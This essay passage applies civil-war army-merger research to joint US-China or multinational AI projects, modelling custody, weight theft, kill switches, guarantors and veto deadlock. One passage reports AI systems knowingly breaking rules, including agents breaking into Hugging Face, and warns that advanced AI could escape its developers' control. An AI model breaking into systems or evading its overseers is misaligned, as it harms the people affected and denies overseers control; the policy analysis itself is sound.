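*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Those countries would have to believe that the American systems they knew about were harmless and that no others existed. To rule out secret data centers, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States.

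A hidden AI project may be harder to find than a hidden army. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images help to estimate a data center's capacity but don't reveal which programs it runs. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes in Perry World House's essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a country may also operate a data center on another country's territory. The owner of a civilian data center could switch it to military work without building anything new, whereas Kiir had to recruit soldiers for his private force.

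A joint AI project is therefore unlikely to reassure its members if any of them could secretly build something better. This inference is strong because the incentive to cheat is the same for merged armies and shared AI projects.

The case against letting each side openly keep its own forces is weaker. Sudan's two main armies avoided a wider war between 2005 and 2011, partly because each could defend itself. Goldstein and Salib's plan would similarly leave each country with its own version of the model and about half the computing power. The fighting in Juba in 2016 shows why the halves would have to be nearly equal, since Machar's guard was large enough to worry Kiir but too small to protect Machar.

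Krebs and Licklider see a faction's refusal to give up its forces as a sign of distrust or incompatible interests, and doubt that the refusal itself is the basic reason peace fails. If the same is true of AI, inspectors would remove a danger by closing a secret laboratory, but the motive for building another laboratory would remain.

### What a defector can take

AI is easier to share than an army in one respect. When a unit deserts, the army loses that unit's soldiers and weapons. When a country copies a joint model's weights and leaves, its partner can still use the model if it has enough chips.

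A defector from an AI project could take far more than a defector from an army. In 2015 a Burundian colonel reportedly deserted with about 40 men. An engineer who copied a model's weights would take the equivalent of the entire army, perhaps without anyone noticing. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. In a joint project, the thief could be a partner government whose staff already work on the project.

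Stolen weights are of little use without chips to run them, and they become less useful as better models appear. Theft is therefore most dangerous when the thief has plenty of computing power and the victim can't soon build a better model.

### Soldiers who refuse and copies that obey

Soldiers in a merged army may refuse an order. Such refusals split Lebanon's army in 1984, but in Burundi in 2015 they kept the army from joining the crackdown on protesters. Copies of an AI model might all carry out the same order. If so, no copy would follow an old commander into rebellion, as Nuer soldiers did in South Sudan, or refuse to fire on protesters. In an essay for Perry World House, Fearon cites research on AI workforces that are "singularly loyal" to one person and whose loyalty others would find hard to detect.

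Developers can train a model to refuse some orders. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a model should behave. But they note that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo such training. The training therefore restrains people who only use the model much more than it restrains whoever has custody of it.

Advanced AI might also not obey anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that it could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that current systems already break rules knowingly. Their evidence includes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Custody of a model therefore does not guarantee that its copies will obey.

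Partners in a joint AI project could all lose control of the AI, a danger with no real counterpart in army mergers. Fear of this might give rivals a reason to cooperate that civil war factions lack, but it would not help either of them detect cheating by the other.

### Custody in the model

In the earlier model, each party has some chance of seizing everything if it strikes first. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of 1 for each party, a division can last only if the two chances add up to at most 1.2. Nobody knows the real chances for AI, so these numbers are only illustrative.

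Suppose that all of a joint project's data centers are in one country. The host country's soldiers could occupy them within hours, which gives the host a 0.9 chance of seizing sole control. Its partner has a 0.5 chance. The host would insist on at least 0.8 of the benefits and the partner on at least 0.4. No division can last, because those shares add up to 1.2.

Now suppose the partners divide the key that decrypts the weights and install kill switches in the data centers. If these safeguards cut the host's chance to 0.6, the sum falls to 1.1 and a deal becomes possible. The host now needs only 0.5 and the partner still needs 0.4, so an equal split would hold. The host has less to gain from cheating, though neither party has become more trustworthy.

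Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War* argues that the advantages of striking first rarely outweigh the costs of war. Custody of AI could be an exception, because the host's forces would already surround the AI they wanted to seize.

Being able to copy the AI can make a deal harder or easier. In the original model, a failed attacker gets nothing, but a country that fails to seize the data centers might still escape with a copy of the weights. If that copy is worth 30 percent of the prize, the host's attempt is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 of the prize before costs, and the partner's is worth 0.65. Together these come to 1.37 times the prize, so the deal fails despite the safeguards.

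On the other hand, two countries can use the same model for medical research at the same time, so their shares of the benefits might add up to more than 1. If the shares add up to 1.3 and sole control is still worth 1, the limit rises to 1.5, so a deal is possible even without safeguards. This helps less if the countries care mainly about military advantage, because one side's gain is the other's loss.

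| Situation | Host's attempt | Partner's attempt | Sum | Limit | Can a division last? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Host has custody, no safeguards | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.20 | No |
| Divided keys and kill switches | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.20 | Yes |
| Same safeguards, but a failed attacker keeps a copy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 1.37 | 1.20 | No |
| No safeguards, but shares can add up to 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 | Yes |
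| Safeguards, but the prize becomes ten times as valuable | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.02 | No |

Patell and Guest argue that powerful AI might produce so much wealth that penalties which seem large today would look trivial. The last row illustrates this with a prize that becomes ten times as valuable while an attacker's losses stay the same, which lowers the limit to 1.02. Partners could avoid this by making penalties grow with the value of the project.

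The safeguards would also have to work while the host's own engineers tried to disable them. Patell and Guest mention the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. These locks restrain individuals but not the military that owns the weapons. A joint project would need locks that restrain a government, which have little precedent.

### When partners give up their own projects

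Several wars began when a faction was about to lose its separate force. Countries or firms would face a similar moment when they had to close their own AI projects and move their researchers and chips into a joint one.

Patell and Guest apply the theory behind this finding to a country that is about to acquire powerful AI. A promise that binds a government today may not bind it once AI has made it much stronger, which they call the "power shift problem". They add that leaders' aims may change too, especially when domination comes within reach. Nimeiri is an example from civil war. His government made peace with southern Sudan in 1972, and he destroyed the settlement 11 years later.

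Change could come much faster with AI than in an army merger. Sudan's generals argued over whether to merge their forces in two years or ten, while Brundage expects that AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months.

A fast change in strength leaves little time for compensation. In the earlier example, side 1 could prevent a war by giving up all its benefits while its strength grew over three periods. If a period is a year and the same change takes three months, side 1 has only a quarter of a year's benefits to give. Side 2 would then get about 2.2 from peace and 4 from fighting.

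Rivals may not agree on which of them is falling behind. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. In Sudan, each proposed timetable threatened a different side, but both generals at least knew roughly how many troops the other had.

But a country that closed its AI project would be less helpless than a faction that had handed over its weapons, because it would keep its army and perhaps its last model, although that model would become less useful as the joint project advanced. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that a country would readily go to war to stop a rival's AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's program, and both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. Some analysts also expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and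 colleagues think war would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The evidence from civil wars is a good argument against sudden handovers that leave one partner much stronger, but it does not let us estimate how likely such a handover would be to cause a war between nuclear powers.

### Guarantors for states and firms

Walter found that civil war settlements usually needed an outside power to enforce them. No outside power could easily punish the United States or China, especially after one of them had gained a decisive advantage. Delaney notes that a country with such an advantage could ignore treaties it had signed earlier. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that no realistic commitment can change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake.

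This is slightly too pessimistic in the model, where a guarantor's penalty of 1 was just enough to permit a deal when the chances added up to 1.4. But the model assumes that an attacker suffers this penalty whether it wins or loses. If others can punish only a failed attempt, a host with a 0.9 chance of success would escape punishment nine times out of ten. The penalty would then have to be 10, as much as the whole prize, to deter the host equally well.

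Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that could still be imposed on a winner. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. That country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The United States might try to recover them by force, but it would have to attack its adversary at the same time. If each operation had an independent 0.8 chance of success, both would succeed with a probability of 0.64. Patell and Guest acknowledge that this idea is far from current policy.

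The United States and China could also police each other, as Scher and colleagues propose for a halt. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that threats to sabotage a rival's AI are not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Gathering the chips at a few sites would make them easier to sabotage, but also easier for the host country to seize.

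The United States and China also have no obvious mediator. Washington drove Sudan's peace process from behind the scenes, according to Good Authority, but nobody has comparable influence over both Washington and Beijing. After their leaders met in May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*.

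Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now. Sheehan proposes that each country make its own AI safer out of self-interest, and that the two share some information about risks and testing. This requires neither trust nor a guarantor, but the race between them would continue.

Firms are in a better position, because courts can enforce their contracts. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) add in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that a company's government can monitor it and take it over if it becomes too powerful. They see no equivalent check on a government-run project, although other countries might threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

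A state that can enforce a deal between firms can also take the AI for itself. Syria protected Lebanon's settlement but favored its own allies, and the United States abandoned the SDF when it came to prefer the government in Damascus. A government that wanted AI for its military might likewise favor one of two partner firms or take over both. The finding that guarantors are helpful therefore applies well to firms if the state is fairly impartial and remains stronger than they are. For the United States and China, it mainly points to the lack of such a guarantor.

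### Deadlock as a safeguard or a danger

When each partner can veto the use of a shared capability, they will sometimes block uses that most of them want. This finding carries over to AI most easily because it follows from the veto rule itself, whether the partners share an army, a laboratory or a fleet of helicopters. But the effects of deadlock depend on what happens outside the agreement.

If the partners control all the leading projects, a deadlock over training the next model amounts to a pause. In the proposal for Forethought, MacAskill suggests that being able to pause for even a few months could be very valuable during rapid progress. He also warns that bureaucracy could make an international project fall behind its competitors.

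Bosnia's dispute over NATO delayed a new government by more than ten months. If a joint AI project had a one-year lead, a ten-month deadlock would cut that lead to two months. With a six-month lead, competitors who kept advancing would end up four months ahead. A veto could restrain the partners while they led, but once behind, they might abandon the agreement to avoid falling further back.

An army that receives no orders stays in its barracks, but an AI system already in use keeps running until somebody stops it. If every change to the system needs unanimous consent, one partner could prevent the others from repairing a dangerous fault. It may be safe to require everyone's agreement before starting a new training run, but safer to let fewer than all the partners order the shutdown of a system in use.

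Giving every partner its own kill switch also has a drawback, because any partner could use it to win an unrelated dispute. Suppose nine countries each have an independent 5 percent chance per year of trying to shut the project down for that reason. If one country can do it alone, the chance of such a shutdown is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37 percent a year. If a shutdown needs two countries, the chance falls to about 7 percent, but a shutdown in a real emergency would then need two countries as well.

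MacAskill and Hadshar use similar arithmetic to argue for joint control. If each leader has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn an AI project into an autocracy, and four leaders would have to cooperate, the chance that all four want this is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. This also assumes that leaders decide independently. Burundi's ruling party neutralized a Tutsi veto by dividing and co-opting the party that held it. If three members of an AI project depended on the fourth for their defense and always followed its lead, the chance would return to 20 percent.

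### Would a joint AI stay out of disputes?

The merged armies of Lebanon, Bosnia and South Africa held together partly because leaders kept them out of the disputes that divided their countries. Krebs and Licklider call Bosnia's army "politically irrelevant" and describe Lebanon's as unavailable in practice to keep the peace at home.

This finding carries over poorly to a joint AI project. An army can be useful without fighting, because it may deter enemies, but partners would build a joint AI to use it every day. The closest counterpart to an army that stays in its barracks is an agreement not to build a certain kind of AI. Even this differs, because it leaves nothing for either partner to seize.

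Partners might instead use a joint AI only for purposes that don't set them against each other. Burundi's army served in Somalia for years without having to take sides at home, and Bosnia's army trains with EUFOR. A joint model could work on vaccines while each country did its own military planning. But Patell and Guest warn that an AI's discoveries could lead to new weapons even if the AI never worked on weapons directly. It would therefore be harder to keep a joint AI out of disputed uses than to keep a merged army in its barracks.

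Heavy use would also give the project power of its own. Roy Licklider, writing for Sustainable Security, warns that a strong army in a weak state invites military domination, and cites Rwanda. MacAskill and Hadshar raise a similar possibility for AI: if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice, even if nobody had designed it as one. A joint project that worked well could therefore be more dangerous than a deadlocked one if the governments overseeing it were weak or divided.

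### Is civil war the wrong comparison?

The best argument against the comparison is that the United States and China, unlike factions in a civil war, have separate territories and governments and would not have to disarm to share an AI project. Walter used this difference to explain why civil wars are hard to end.

Fearon's essay for Perry World House strengthens the argument. He doubts that AGI would let a country reliably destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons or block every way of delivering them. A first strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together beforehand. The target could respond with decoys, better-protected communications or new delivery systems. New weapons also take time to build, which gives the other side time to adapt. Fearon points to North Korea, which is far weaker than the United States but can deter an invasion. A nuclear power whose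 partner had cheated it out of a joint AI project would be in a similar position.

In the model, nuclear weapons reduce each party's chance of seizing everything and raise the cost of trying. If that cost rises from 1 to 3 for each party, the highest total of their chances at which a deal is possible rises from 1.2 to 1.6. A deal is then possible even when one party has unprotected custody and the chances add up to 1.4. On this view, nuclear arms control is a better guide than civil war for states, and joint ventures are a better guide for firms.

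This argument is strong as long as AI does not give one country a decisive advantage. If it does, the loser's army and borders no longer protect it, and the comparison with civil war becomes much closer. Delaney thinks a country that alone developed superintelligence would more likely than not gain such an advantage, while a commenter on the essay put the chance below 10 percent. Rendall and colleagues note that even unfounded fears of a first strike could make leaders quicker to attack in a crisis.

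Nuclear deterrence would also protect only some of the partners. Of the nine founders in MacAskill's proposal, only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons. The other seven would depend on the United States to honor the agreement and, for the most part, to defend them. Their position would be closer to that of the Syrian Democratic Forces, which relied on American protection until the United States changed sides.

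Civil wars also show what happens after rivals sign a deal. Arms control usually leaves each side in command of its own weapons, so it offers less evidence about joint command, mixed staff or a partner that slowly takes over. On these matters, the comparison with civil wars is most useful for identifying ways a deal can fail. It gives much less reason to hope that a joint laboratory would itself create peace, because Krebs and Licklider found little evidence that joint armies did. If political conditions explain both successful mergers and lasting peace, the United States and China may be able to run such a laboratory only once they have less reason to fear each other.
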